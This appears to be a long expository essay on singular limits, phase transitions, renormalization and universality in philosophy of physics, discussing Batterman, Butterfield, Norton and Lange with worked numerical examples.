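| 2 | 0.02 | 0.920000 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.915200 | 0.0004 |
| 9 | 0.00036 | 0.915456 | 0.0002 |
| 15 | 0.0013 | 0.914840 | 0.0008 |
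| 20 | 0.024 | 0.931943 | 0.016 |
| 30 | 265 | 200.27 | 199.36 |

The series diverges because the expansion of 1/(1 + xt) is valid only when xt is less than 1, while the integral runs over all values of t. At x = 0.1, the expansion is wrong for every t above 10. The factor e^(−t) makes that region almost negligible in the true integral, but the high powers of t in the series magnify its contribution. The integral itself diverges if x is negative, however close to zero, because 1 + xt then reaches zero at some t.

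A divergent series can still be very accurate if it is cut off at the right term. At x = 0.01 the smallest term is about 10⁻⁴², and stopping there gives an error no larger than that term. Mathematicians call such a series *asymptotic*. For any fixed number of terms the error vanishes as x goes to zero, but for any fixed x it grows without bound as the number of terms increases, so the two limits do not commute. The mathematician Niels Henrik Abel wrote in 1828 that divergent series were "an invention of the devil". Berry, who quotes him, replies that they are often the best way to calculate a physical quantity and sometimes the only one.

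### What a singular limit rules out

Batterman concludes from the singular limit in optics that the relation between wave and ray optics is not a genuine reduction, and that the region between them needs a theory of its own. Berry uses much of the same mathematics but denies that it counts against reduction in general. He thinks the links between theories exist but are subtle.

Wayne (2010), in *Emergence and Singular Limits*, objects to the step from a singular limit to a failure of explanation. His counterexample is the van der Pol oscillator, which the philosopher Alexander Rueger had treated as a case of emergence:

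x″ + x = ε(1 − x²)x′

With ε = 0 this is an ordinary frictionless oscillator, which keeps whatever amplitude it starts with. But for any small positive ε, every motion except complete rest settles towards an amplitude of about 2. The limit is singular because the long-run amplitude of a moving oscillator depends on how it started when ε = 0, but not when ε is small and positive.

The equation itself explains the preferred amplitude. The term on the right feeds energy into the oscillator when x is between −1 and 1 and drains energy when x is outside that range. Averaging over one swing of amplitude A gives, for small ε,

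dA/dt = (εA/2)(1 − A²/4)

The gain and the loss cancel at amplitude A = 2. With ε = 0.01, an oscillator that starts at amplitude 1 reaches 1.38 by time 100 and 1.98 by time 500. With ε = 0.0001, it is still at 1.004 at time 100 and doesn't reach 1.98 until time 50,000. The limits of small ε and long time do not commute, but the calculation uses nothing beyond the original equation.

The method of approximation matters. *Center or Limit Cycle* (2010) works out the obvious method, which starts from the solution at ε = 0 and adds a correction proportional to ε. Part of the correction grows in proportion to time, so for the oscillator with ε = 0.01, the method gives an amplitude of 4.75 by time 1,000, when the true value is almost exactly 2. Wayne holds that whether a property is emergent depends on details of the approximation methods, not on whether a limit is singular. One counterexample is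 enough to refute the general claim that explanation fails whenever a limit is singular, though it could still fail in a particular case for another reason.

Joshua Rosaler makes a related complaint in *'Formal' vs. 'Empirical' Approaches to Quantum-Classical Reduction* (2015), that philosophers who think a singular limit prevents quantum mechanics from accounting for the successes of classical mechanics have to explain why those successes require that limit to be regular. In Berry's example of the lamps, success doesn't require a regular limit, because wave optics together with averaging gives the brightness that people measure.

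Butterfield complains that philosophers use the word "singular" loosely. In *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014), he points out that physicists can sometimes model the same phenomenon with either a singular limit or a continuous one, and that the continuous model may be at least as rigorous. He also notes that Batterman no longer regards the singularities as real obstacles to every limiting relation between theories. Much of the remaining dispute is about phase transitions, such as boiling, where physicists use the thermodynamic limit to obtain a sharp change that the equations don't give for any finite number of molecules.

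## Phase transitions in finite matter

At ordinary atmospheric pressure, water is a liquid at 99 °C and a gas at 101 °C, and the gas is about 1,600 times less dense. Such a sudden change is a *phase transition*. Thermodynamics, the theory of heat in bulk matter, represents it as a jump in a quantity such as density, or as a point where some quantity becomes infinite. Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of bulk matter from its molecules, gives no such jump for a finite number of molecules. But real water boils with a finite number of molecules, about 3 × 10²⁵ per litre.

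### Why a finite sum cannot jump

The standard example is the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. It has N sites on a lattice, each with a "spin" that points up or down, and neighbouring spins have less energy when they agree. The N spins have 2ᴺ possible arrangements. At temperature T, an arrangement s with energy E(s) has probability e^(−E(s)/kT)/Z, where k is Boltzmann's constant and Z, the *partition function*, is a sum over all arrangements:

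Z = Σ e^(−E(s)/kT)

Physicists then calculate the free energy, F = −kT ln Z, and obtain the magnetization, the heat capacity and other bulk quantities from its derivatives.

Every term in Z is positive and is an *analytic* function of temperature and magnetic field, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Z is a finite sum of these terms, so it is also positive and analytic, which makes its logarithm analytic. F therefore has no corners, and its derivatives have no jumps or infinite peaks. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same argument for any model with finitely many variables that each take finitely many values.

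The argument fails for infinite systems. In the thermodynamic limit, where particle number and volume go to infinity at fixed density, the free energy per site can converge to a function with a corner, much as the smooth curves xⁿ converge to a function with a jump. The physicist Leo Kadanoff concluded that "the existence of a phase transition requires an infinite system". Physicists took time to accept this. Butterfield recounts that Hendrik Kramers put the question to a vote at a 1937 meeting in memory of Johannes van der Waals.

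Craig Callender turned the difficulty into a paradox in 2001, and *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (Lavis, Kühn and Frigg, 2021) restates and extends it. The paradox consists of four statements that each look true: real systems are finite; they have phase transitions; a phase transition occurs when the partition function has a singularity, such as a jump or an infinity; and statistical mechanics describes phase transitions using that function. The statements contradict each other if finite systems have no singularities.

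The smoothness result holds for the sum above, which assumes a fixed temperature. For an isolated system with a fixed energy, physicists use the entropy instead, and its derivatives can have many singularities even when N is finite. According to *A microcanonical approach to criticality in the mean-field φ⁴ model* (2026), most of these singularities usually disappear in the thermodynamic limit, so a singularity in a finite system is not a reliable sign of a phase transition.

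### A block of spins in a weak field

Suppose N spins are locked together, so that all of them point up or all of them point down. Each has magnetic moment μ, and there is a magnetic field h pointing up. The two states have energies −Nμh and +Nμh. Writing x for μh/kT, their probabilities are proportional to e^(Nx) and e^(−Nx). The average magnetization, as a fraction of its maximum, is therefore

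m = (e^(Nx) − e^(−Nx)) / (e^(Nx) + e^(−Nx)) = tanh(Nx)

For a spin with an electron's magnetic moment at room temperature, x = 10⁻¹⁰ corresponds to a field about a thousandth as strong as the Earth's.

| Number of spins N | m at x = 10⁻¹⁰ | m at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00000001 | 0 |
| 10⁹ | 0.0997 | 0 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.762 | 0 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.999999996 | 0 |
| 10²⁰ | practically 1 | 0 |

The curve of m against x is smooth for every finite N, but its slope at x = 0 is N. As N grows, the curve approaches a step from −1 to 1. The free energy per spin, −(kT/N) ln(2 cosh Nx), approaches −μ|h|, which has a corner at h = 0.

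Spins in a real magnet are not locked together, but the full Ising model in two or more dimensions behaves similarly below a critical temperature. Its magnetization changes from negative to positive over a range of fields that narrows as N grows. Butterfield points out that boiling follows the same pattern, with density in place of magnetization and pressure in place of the field.

### Zeros that close in on the real axis

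In 1952 Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee explained how a singularity can develop from smooth functions. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (Butterfield and Bouatta, 2011) describes Yang and Lee's original example, a gas of hard particles that attract each other at short range, in a box that holds at most N of them. The partition function is then a polynomial of degree N in a variable z, which measures how readily the surroundings supply particles. Only positive values of z are physically possible, and the polynomial has no zeros there because all its coefficients are positive.

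A polynomial of degree N still has N zeros among the complex numbers, counting repeated ones. The logarithm of Z is singular at each zero and analytic elsewhere, and its power series around any point converges only as far as the nearest zero. If the zeros approach a point on the positive real axis as N grows, the radius of convergence around that point shrinks to zero, and the limit can have a singularity there.

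We can find the zeros exactly for the block of locked spins. With z = e^(2x), its partition function is zero when zᴺ = −1. The solutions are N points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 in the complex plane. Zero field corresponds to z = 1, and the nearest zeros are about 0.03 away when N = 100 and about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ away when N = 10²⁰. No zero lies at z = 1 for any finite N, but in the limit the zeros fill the circle, which crosses the positive real axis there.

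Lee and Yang proved that the zeros of the ordinary Ising magnet lie on this circle too. Above the critical temperature, the zeros leave a gap around z = 1 even in the thermodynamic limit, so the magnetization doesn't jump.

Butterfield and Bouatta also describe an electrical analogy. The zeros correspond to electric charges, and the real part of ln Z, divided by N, corresponds to the electric potential. When charges fill a line, the potential stays continuous across it, but its slope changes abruptly. That change of slope corresponds to the jump in magnetization or density.

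### Which limit matches a real magnet

If N goes to infinity while the field is positive, and the field then shrinks to zero, the block's magnetization stays at 1. If the field goes to zero first, the magnetization is 0 for every N, so the two limits do not commute. *Mean field theory of spin glasses* (2010) gives the general rule for a magnet below its critical temperature. If the field vanishes after N has gone to infinity, the magnetization is +m* or −m*, depending on the direction of the field.

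A fridge magnet matches this order of limits, because it stays magnetized when no outside field is present. The other order gives zero magnetization because it averages over both directions equally. A finite magnet can reverse, and over a long enough time it would point in each direction half the time.

For a small magnetic particle, the typical time between reversals is roughly

t = 10⁻⁹ seconds × e^(B/kT)

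where B is the energy barrier between the two directions and is proportional to the particle's volume. A barrier of 20kT gives half a second. Doubling the volume raises the barrier to 40kT and the time to about seven years. Doubling it again gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ years, more than a hundred million times the age of the universe. So a measurement that lasts a minute finds an average near zero for the smallest of these particles and a steady magnetization for the largest.

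Observation time is therefore a third limit parameter, alongside size and field. In *A model of magnetic friction with the infinite-range interaction* (2020), the infinite system has a steady state that no finite system has. In simulations, the difference arises because relaxation takes longer as N grows and never finishes in the limit. A large finite system can therefore stay close to the infinite system's steady state for a long time before leaving it.

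*Out-of-equilibrium finite-time percolation transitions and spinodal-like behaviors after quenches* (2026) reports simulations of Ising magnets that start magnetized against the field. They stay magnetized against it for longer when the field is weaker. At a field of 0.07 in the model's units, lattices 200 sites across reproduced the infinite-system curve, but weaker fields required larger lattices.

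### Batterman against Butterfield

In *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, Batterman originally concluded from the paradox that phase transitions are "genuine physical discontinuities" and that thermodynamics is right to represent them as singularities. Batterman also denied that smooth functions could approximate these singularities, on the grounds that the limit is singular. In 1972, the physicist Philip Anderson had likewise called the thermodynamic limit "not only convenient but essential".

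By 2010 Batterman had softened this position, admitting to having spoken "rather sloppily of genuine physical singularities" and recommending talk of a qualitative change at a given scale instead. In a 2017 tribute to Kadanoff, Batterman wrote that explaining real finite systems requires mathematical infinities but does not require any real system to be infinite.

Butterfield agrees that the thermodynamic limit lets physicists deduce behaviour that the finite theory lacks, namely a true singularity. But he also argues that a weaker form of the behaviour occurs "before we get to the limit", and that this weaker form is the physically real one. The density of boiling water changes very steeply, but there is no reason to think that it changes infinitely steeply.

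Butterfield uses a sequence of functions to explain why the limit seems mysterious. The Nth function equals −1 to the left of −1/N, rises in a straight line to 1 at 1/N, and stays there. Each function is continuous, but the limit is a step. If we record only whether a function is continuous, the limit looks completely unlike the functions before it, even though the Nth function's values differ from the step's only between −1/N and 1/N. The block of spins behaves in the same way. With N = 10²⁰, its magnetization is within 1 per cent of the step except in fields trillions of times weaker than the Earth's.

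This answers Batterman's objection to approximation. Experiments measure values, and a smooth function can approximate the values of a function that has a jump, even though it cannot approximate the property of having one.

Butterfield argues that infinite models are justified because they are convenient and accurate enough, and he applies this to phase transitions too. Besides having no edges, such models let physicists use calculus, which is often easier than arithmetic with enormous finite numbers. For example, a cube of air one micrometre across contains about 25 million molecules, and random motion changes that number by only about 0.02 per cent. A cube 10 nanometres across contains about 25, and the number typically varies by 20 per cent, so the density fluctuates sharply as molecules enter and leave. In the limit where the molecules become infinitely numerous and infinitely light,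 the air has a smooth density at every point, which physicists can differentiate.

*Dynamics of states of infinite quantum systems* (2026) partly supports both sides. The magnetic susceptibility, which measures how strongly a magnet responds to a small change in the field, becomes infinite at the critical temperature in the thermodynamic limit. In a large finite magnet, it stays finite at that temperature but agrees extremely closely with the limiting formula nearby. But the paper also holds that physicists need infinite systems to define what happens after an infinite time.

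Norton thinks the wider debate, about whether phase transitions show that thermodynamics does not reduce to statistical mechanics, conflates two contrasts. One is between molecular and thermodynamic descriptions, and the other is between systems with few components and systems with many. Ten molecules of water do not boil, but this is compatible with a molecular explanation of why 10²⁵ of them do.

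Batterman's remaining argument concerns the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly replaces a system with a coarser description of it. The method relies on *fixed points*, descriptions that a further step leaves unchanged, and Batterman asks how anyone could find these without an infinite system. Lavis and colleagues reply that each step relates one finite system to another, and that physicists can find a fixed point by solving an equation instead of taking infinitely many steps. Their reply weakens the claim that infinity is indispensable, though the infinite limit remains useful for finding exact laws and classifying transitions.

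### Is 10²³ large enough?

*Had We But World Enough, and Time... But We Don't!* (Palacios 2018) argues that the limiting behaviour must appear at sizes that occur in nature, not just at some finite size. For phase transitions it does, since quantities such as the susceptibility are already very close to their limiting values at 10²³ particles. Butterfield mentions the actual size of the system in his justification, but Palacios notes that later versions of it often leave this out.

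Palacios contrasts this with the infinite-time limit, in which physicists replace the average of a quantity over time with its average over all possible states. A toy model with fleas on two dogs shows how slowly a system can approach such a limit. Suppose there are 100 fleas, and at each step one chosen at random jumps to the other dog. In the long run, the fleas spend an equal share of the time in every arrangement. But any particular arrangement recurs on average only once every 2¹⁰⁰ jumps, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion jumps per second.

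Palacios (2020), in *Phase Transitions in Science*, calls a limit controllable if we know how large the parameter must be for the limit to approximate the finite system well. To apply an argument about the limit of intelligence to real systems, we would likewise need to know how much computing power is enough. Even a proof that some behaviour appears at a finite level of computing power would not show that anyone will reach that level.

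For phase transitions, *finite-size scaling* provides this kind of control. The *correlation length*, ξ, is roughly the distance over which spins influence one another. Near a critical temperature T_c it grows as

ξ ∝ |T/T_c − 1|^(−ν)

where ν is about 0.63 for the three-dimensional Ising model. A magnet L sites across behaves almost as if it were infinite while ξ is much smaller than L. Once ξ is about as large as L, the edges matter and the singularity becomes a rounded peak. Setting ξ equal to L shows that the rounding occupies a range of temperatures proportional to L^(−1/ν). The table takes the constant of proportionality to be 1 and the critical temperature to be 1,000 kelvin.

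| Sites along each edge | Total sites | Rounded fraction of T_c | Range in kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10³ | 0.026 | 26 |
| 100 | 10⁶ | 0.0007 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 10⁹ | 0.00002 | 0.02 |
| 10⁸ | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The peak in the susceptibility also gets taller, by a factor of about 90 for each tenfold increase in L. In a lump of metal, the rounding is far too narrow to notice. According to Lavis and colleagues, experimenters have seen such effects only fairly recently, in thin films. The rounding is easy to see in computer simulations, which use much smaller systems, and physicists work out how the infinite system would behave from how the rounding changes with size.

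Lavis and colleagues resolve the paradox by denying that transitions in nature are singular. An experimenter would need infinitely precise control of the temperature to establish a true jump, and would have to measure an infinite quantity to establish a true infinity. A finite system instead has an *incipient singularity*, a peak or steep slope that approaches a singularity as the system gets larger.

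A single size cannot show whether a peak or slope will do this. Suppose each spin in an Ising ring interacts only with its two neighbours, and the temperature is such that the correlation length is about 200 sites. In a ring of 20 spins, all the spins point the same way 99.9 per cent of the time, so the ring looks like a magnet. A ring of 20,000 spins has about 50 boundaries between stretches of up spins and stretches of down spins, and the stretches largely cancel out. An infinite ring has no magnetization without a field at any temperature above absolute zero. A short observation can mislead in the same way as a small size. *The generalized density of states in a one-dimensional Ising model* (2025) describes cold finite systems that seem permanently magnetized over a short observation but reverse during a longer one.

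Lavis and colleagues also show that the magnetization of such a ring in a field is exactly that of an infinite ring multiplied by tanh(N/2ξ), where N is the number of spins and ξ is the correlation length in that field. This factor is 0.46 when the ring is one correlation length around, 0.987 at five and 0.9999 at ten. So a few hundred spins can be enough to treat a system as infinite if ξ is short, but a billion can be too few if ξ is long enough.

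The philosopher Paul Mainwood proposed a simpler solution in 2006. Under his proposal, a finite system has a phase transition if the corresponding infinite system has a singularity. Butterfield endorses the idea and allows adding the condition that the finite system be large enough. Without that condition, even four Ising spins in a square count as having a phase transition. Lavis and colleagues object that Mainwood's original version also puts the transition at the infinite system's critical temperature, which for a square lattice is about 2.27 in the model's units. The heat capacity of the four spins has only a broad hump, peaking at about 1.26. Physicists also often work in the opposite direction, using finite systems to estimate an unknown critical temperature.

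Their own definition of a large system is more demanding. The simple laws for the infinite system hold only close to the critical temperature, but very close to it, a system's finite size smooths out the behavior they predict. A system counts as large if there is a range of temperatures in between where neither effect causes a noticeable departure from those laws. Whether a system is large therefore depends on the transition and the quantity being measured, as well as on the number of particles.

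### When the model fails before the limit

Butterfield raises a further problem that most of the literature on limits overlooks. As N grows, a model can stop describing anything real while N is still finite. This happened with the roulette wheel, and it happens with a gas or liquid once gravity matters.

Imagine a ball of water far from any planet, kept warm and under an outside pressure of one atmosphere. Its own gravity adds a pressure at the centre of

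P = (2π/3) G ρ² R²

where G is the gravitational constant, ρ the density and R the radius. For a litre of water this is negligible. At a radius of about 27 kilometres it reaches one atmosphere, which doubles the total pressure at the centre and raises the boiling point there from 100 °C to about 120 °C. The ball then contains about 3 × 10⁴² molecules. The usual model, which leaves out gravity, still predicts one boiling point throughout.

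If the model includes gravity, the free energy per molecule has no finite limit as the number of molecules N grows. The gravitational energy of a ball of molecules at fixed density is proportional to N²/R, and the radius R grows as N^(1/3), so the gravitational energy per molecule grows as N^(2/3).

Butterfield does not think this undermines the usual treatment of boiling, because the steep change in density appears at much smaller N than the effects of gravity do. A litre of water is large enough to show the steep change and about 10¹⁷ times too small for gravity to matter. The thermodynamic limit describes how water would behave if we could keep adding more of it without gravity having any effect, and this description matches real water over the wide range of sizes in between.

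Some systems have no such middle range. The stars in a galaxy attract one another at every distance, and models that treat them like the molecules of a gas have no thermodynamic limit. *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, by Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues, summarizes the philosopher Katie Robertson's argument that statistical mechanics nonetheless applies successfully to such systems.

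## Universality and the irrelevance of detail

Every fluid has a critical temperature, above which liquid and vapour are no longer distinct. For water it is 374 °C and for carbon dioxide 31 °C. Their molecules are very different, but just below the critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks to zero according to the same mathematical law in both fluids as the temperature rises. The magnetization of some magnets also follows this law. Physicists call this *universality*, meaning the same large-scale behaviour in systems that differ in their small-scale details.

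Batterman holds that such patterns need an asymptotic explanation, like the one for pendulums, in which taking a limit shows that most details make no difference. In its strongest form, the claim is that no other kind of explanation is enough, because someone could have a complete causal account of every case and still not know why the cases are alike.

### One rainbow and all rainbows

The bands in a particular rainbow may depend on the sizes and shapes of the drops in that shower. Batterman argues that explaining one rainbow, or even each rainbow in turn, does not explain why rainbows look so similar when every shower is different. We could not tell from a list of all the drops in all the showers which of their properties matter.

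Batterman (2004), in *Response to Belot's "Whose Devil?"*, uses this distinction against the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws and particular conditions. Hempel thought that a general explanation of rainbows would account for any instance. Batterman objects that each deduction would start from different drops, and that we can generalize only once we know which differences to ignore. The physicist Michael Fisher made a similar point about critical temperatures. A computer powerful enough to solve the quantum equations for a whole fluid might give the right answer, but we still wouldn't understand why it was right.

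The claim that a limit is needed to show that details are irrelevant is harder to defend. Hooker points out that conservation of energy can also show this. For example, a ball that slides without friction from a height of 5 metres reaches the bottom at 9.9 metres per second, whatever the shape of the slope, and the proof involves no limit. For critical temperatures, though, limits are the usual way to show that details don't matter.

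### Grouping, rescaling and repeating

Physicists use the renormalization group to find out which details matter at large scales. Its steps are easiest to follow with a long list of independent random numbers that have an average of 0 and a typical spread of 1:

1. Group the numbers in pairs and add each pair.
2. Divide each sum by √2, which brings the spread back to 1.
3. Repeat with the new, shorter list.

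Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and excess kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are compared with those of the bell-shaped normal curve. Each round divides the skewness by √2 and the excess kurtosis by 2. The table starts from two very different distributions, random waiting times (such as those between clicks of a Geiger counter) and coin tosses scored as +1 or −1. The coin tosses have no skewness.

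| Rounds | Numbers in each group | Skewness, waiting times | Excess kurtosis, waiting times | Excess kurtosis, coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.006 | −0.002 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.002 | 0.000006 | −0.000002 |

Both lists approach the normal curve, which is a fixed point because another round leaves it unchanged. Some parameters grow instead of fading. For example, if the average starts at 0.01 instead of 0, each round multiplies it by √2, so it reaches 0.32 after 10 rounds and 10.24 after 20. Physicists call parameters that fade *irrelevant* and parameters that grow *relevant*.

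Not every distribution approaches the normal curve. If the tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite, the procedure converges to a different distribution or does not converge at all. Even when the variance is finite, the tails matter if someone selects only the most extreme values.

In a magnet, the spins influence one another, so the procedure has to account for their interactions. Batterman reproduces an illustration by Kadanoff of a square of 81 spins. The first step is to divide the square into nine blocks of nine and replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of the nine do. The second is to shrink the picture until the new spins are as far apart as the old ones were. The last is to choose interactions between the new spins that reproduce the original behaviour as closely as possible, and according to Batterman there is no explicit recipe for doing this.

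Suppose we apply the procedure to a three-dimensional Ising magnet near its critical temperature, doubling the length scale each time. Each doubling multiplies the distance from the critical temperature by about 3 and the magnetic field by about 5.6, so both are relevant. Interactions between more distant neighbours also affect the magnet, but their effects shrink with each doubling, and the slowest to fade shrinks to about 56 per cent of its previous size. After ten doublings, the distance from the critical temperature has grown by a factor of about 60,000, while the slowest-fading effect has shrunk to 0.3 per cent of its original size.

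The growth rates give the exponents. Each doubling of the spacing halves the correlation length, measured in units of the new spacing, and triples the distance from the critical temperature. The exponent ν in the law for the correlation length is therefore ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63. This number depends on how the procedure behaves near the fixed point, so any material that comes close to the same fixed point has the same exponent.

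### A fluid and a magnet

Let t be the distance from the critical temperature as a fraction of that temperature. Just below the critical temperature, the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour is proportional to t^β, and so is the magnetization of a magnet. The exponent β describes how quickly both quantities disappear as t approaches zero.

Chang, Dommes and colleagues calculated two other exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model, η = 0.0362976 and ν = 0.6299710, in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (2024). The standard relation β = ν(1 + η)/2 then gives β = 0.3264. For real fluids, *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists measured values of β of 0.324 and 0.341, each with a stated error of 0.002. In the 1960s, Peter Heller and George Benedek measured about 0.33 for manganese fluoride,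 a magnetic crystal whose neighbouring spins point in opposite directions.

| System | Source of the value | β |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids | Measurement | 0.324 and 0.341 |
| Manganese fluoride | Measurement | about 0.33 |
| Ising model in three dimensions | Calculation | 0.3264 |
| Ising model in two dimensions | Exact solution | 0.125 |
| Mean-field theory, which ignores fluctuations | Exact solution | 0.5 |

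The measurements rule out the values in the last two rows, although 0.341 differs from the calculated value by about seven times its stated error. One likely reason is that the law is exact only in the limit as t goes to zero, and experimenters have to work at some distance from that limit. Fluids also lack the Ising model's symmetry between up and down. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* explains that this adds corrections that magnets do not have, but that they fade close to the critical point.

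Physicists have also had to learn which details matter. Using data from 1971, Batterman puts superfluid helium in the same class as ordinary fluids, because the measured exponents agreed within experimental error. Physicists now put it in a different class, because describing its order at each point takes two numbers, while one is enough for a fluid. *Conformal bootstrap* (2025) reports that even in that class, theory and a very precise experiment on liquid helium disagree in the fourth digit.

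Reehorst (2026), in *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap*, notes that calculations like that of Chang and colleagues are not yet theorems, partly because they test sample points and use rounded arithmetic. Reehorst proves the first rigorous bounds on η and ν. These bounds place β between 0.285 and 0.373 for any theory that meets a stated list of conditions. No one has proved that only one theory meets them, or that fluids and Ising magnets share a fixed point. The case for universality here rests on renormalization arguments and the agreement between experiments and calculations.

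### Does renormalization need an infinite system?

Batterman argues that explaining universality requires the infinite limit. A system reaches the renormalization group's fixed point only if it is exactly critical, with an infinite correlation length, so that one can repeat the renormalization step forever. Real systems start close to a critical one, and we understand them by studying the region around the fixed point. Batterman adds that if the method explained only infinite systems, it would be "hardly worthy of a Nobel prize".

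Norton argues that the renormalization group method uses only finite systems and their limit properties. In three dimensions, grouping spins into blocks b sites across reduces the number of spins from N to N/b³, which is a reduction only if N is finite. Each step must also leave the partition function Z unchanged. For an infinite system, Z is zero or infinity, so requiring it to stay the same would not determine how the interactions change.

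Norton treats the critical point in a diagram of renormalization as a place to record limit properties. He compares it to the point for zero curvature in a diagram that arranges spheres by curvature, since no sphere has zero curvature. He also thinks renormalization explains universality in just the way Hempel described, by deducing it from the laws of statistical mechanics and a broad class of conditions.

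The random-number example supports Norton's view that infinity is not needed. Every row of the table describes finite groups, and one can find the normal curve without infinitely many rounds. Lavis and colleagues hold the same for fixed points in physics. But this does not affect Batterman's claim about what needs explaining. Whether or not the method uses an infinite system, it shows why nearly all the differences between water and a magnet have no effect on β.

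### Between the start and the end

*Intermediate asymptotics* is the study of a system's behaviour at scales large enough that its starting conditions no longer matter, but too small for it to have reached its end state.

Suppose someone puts a millimetre-wide blob of dye in the middle of a narrow tube of still water one metre long. If the dye spreads at a typical rate, D = 10⁻⁹ square metres per second, then its concentration at distance x from the middle after time t is nearly proportional to

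e^(−x²/4Dt) / √t

After a day the dye has a typical spread of 13 millimetres, and after 100 days 13 centimetres. The blob's original shape hardly matters even after one day, when its original width adds only about 0.3 per cent to the spread. But after several years, the dye is even throughout the tube and the bell shape has gone. The bell shape therefore appears as a limit only if the tube's length goes to infinity before time does.

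Universality near a critical point also applies over a middle range of lengths, from the spacing between molecules or spins up to the correlation length. Kadanoff wrote that between these two scales there are "no nearby characteristic lengths", so nothing distinguishes one size from another.

The number of doublings that fit within the correlation length depends on the distance from the critical temperature. At t = 0.0001, the correlation length is roughly 330 spacings, which allows about eight doublings and reduces the slowest detail to fade to below 1 per cent of its original size. At t = 0.1, the correlation length is about four spacings, which allows only two doublings and leaves the same detail at about 30 per cent. In some fluids made of charged particles, the Ising exponents may appear only extremely close to the critical temperature. Experiments further from it seemed to support the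 mean-field value of 0.5, and physicists argued for years about which universality class these fluids belonged to.

### The bright edge of a rainbow

Batterman's main optical example is the rainbow. In ray optics, sunlight enters a drop, reflects once from the back and leaves. A ray that meets the surface at an angle i and bends to an angle r inside the water comes out at an angle of 4r − 2i from the direction opposite the sun.

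This angle is zero for a ray through the centre of the drop, rises to a maximum of about 42 degrees for rays that enter 86 per cent of the way to the edge, and then falls. Near the maximum, the rays bunch together. Rays that enter between 80 and 92 per cent of the way to the edge come out within 1.4 degrees of each other, while those that enter less than 12 per cent of the way to the edge spread over about 7 degrees. This bunching produces the rainbow, and the line along which it happens is called a caustic.

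The caustic explains why different showers produce similar rainbows. The angles do not depend on the size of a round drop, and flattening the drop slightly moves the maximum a little but does not remove it.

Ray optics wrongly predicts infinite brightness at the maximum. Wave optics gives a bright band of finite brightness, with fainter fringes inside it. The fringe width is proportional to (λ/R)^(2/3), where λ is the wavelength and R is the radius of the drop, so a drop eight times as wide gives fringes a quarter as wide. The pattern is otherwise the same. Berry describes such patterns as "wave fringes decorating ray singularities".

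Batterman concludes that wave optics, though more fundamental than ray optics, cannot fully explain the rainbow by itself. Belot (2003), in *Whose Devil?*, replies that one can define the mathematics of rays within the mathematics of waves, and that only the waves need a physical interpretation. A mathematician who had never heard of light rays could study the wave equation for short waves, find the fringes and prove that they survive small changes in the drop. We would only have to tell them which symbols stand for brightness and which for the drop.

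Batterman accepts that the wave equation contains this information, but thinks we need rays to see what it means. To say how a change in a drop affects its rainbow, we have to describe the rays (lines of concentrated light) that leave the drop, and the curve along which they gather, called a caustic. Michael Redhead accused Batterman of treating the rays as real. Batterman denies this, and says an idealization can be essential to an explanation without describing anything real.

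Belot's argument adequately defends wave optics as a complete physical theory. Batterman's reply shows at most that people need the language of rays to understand what the theory implies. Batterman also infers a new kind of emergence from the singular limit, and Hooker objects to this step with a comparison. A meteorologist may have to use the words "flying saucer" to explain why people who saw a cloud reported one, but that does not commit the meteorologist to the existence of flying saucers. The pendulum's limit is regular, yet pendulums of the same length made of different materials share a frequency. So universality does not require a singular limit, and it is not evidence of emergence in Batterman's sense.

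### Models that look nothing like their targets

*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) extends the thesis to very simple models. Its main example is a lattice gas, a computer model in which particles move along a hexagonal grid and collide according to simple rules. Although real liquids have no such grid, the average motion of many particles in the model reproduces the smooth flow of a liquid through a pipe, with the speed highest in the middle and falling towards the walls along a parabola.

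Batterman and Rice argue that the lattice gas explains the flow because renormalization shows that its differences from the liquid are irrelevant, not because it resembles the liquid. The features that matter are local interactions between particles, conservation of quantities such as momentum, and enough symmetry. An earlier lattice gas on a square grid also conserved momentum but had too little symmetry, so its large-scale flow depended on the direction of the grid lines, unlike a real liquid's.

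Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, argues that this account turns into the common-features account it was meant to replace, because belonging to the same universality class is itself a common feature. Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, also holds that renormalization explains universality by identifying what different systems share. Batterman agrees that the systems share features such as dimension and symmetry, but says that an explanation must also show why those features are the important ones. Lange rejects this requirement, holding that if a symmetry explains how a fluid behaves, the explanation is not incomplete just because it does not say where the symmetry comes from.

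Lange also objects that class membership is symmetric. If it allows the lattice gas to explain the liquid, it should also allow the liquid to explain the lattice gas, but scientists do not explain simple models that way. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* replies that neither system explains the other, because the renormalization argument explains why both have the same pattern.

Lange and Reutlinger are right that the finished explanation cites common features, but Batterman's demand matters when someone applies a model to a new case. Both lattice gases shared many features with real liquids, but only one flowed like a liquid. A list of shared features supports a prediction only if someone has shown that the omitted features make no difference.

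### Changing what the limit left out

Kadanoff defined universality by how a system responds to such changes. If an interaction between second-nearest neighbours is gradually added to a magnet in which only nearest neighbours interact, the critical temperature and the overall size of the magnetization change, but β stays the same. Other changes affect β. In three dimensions, it rises to about 0.37 if the spins can point in any direction instead of only up or down. If the magnet is a single layer of up-or-down spins, it falls to 0.125.

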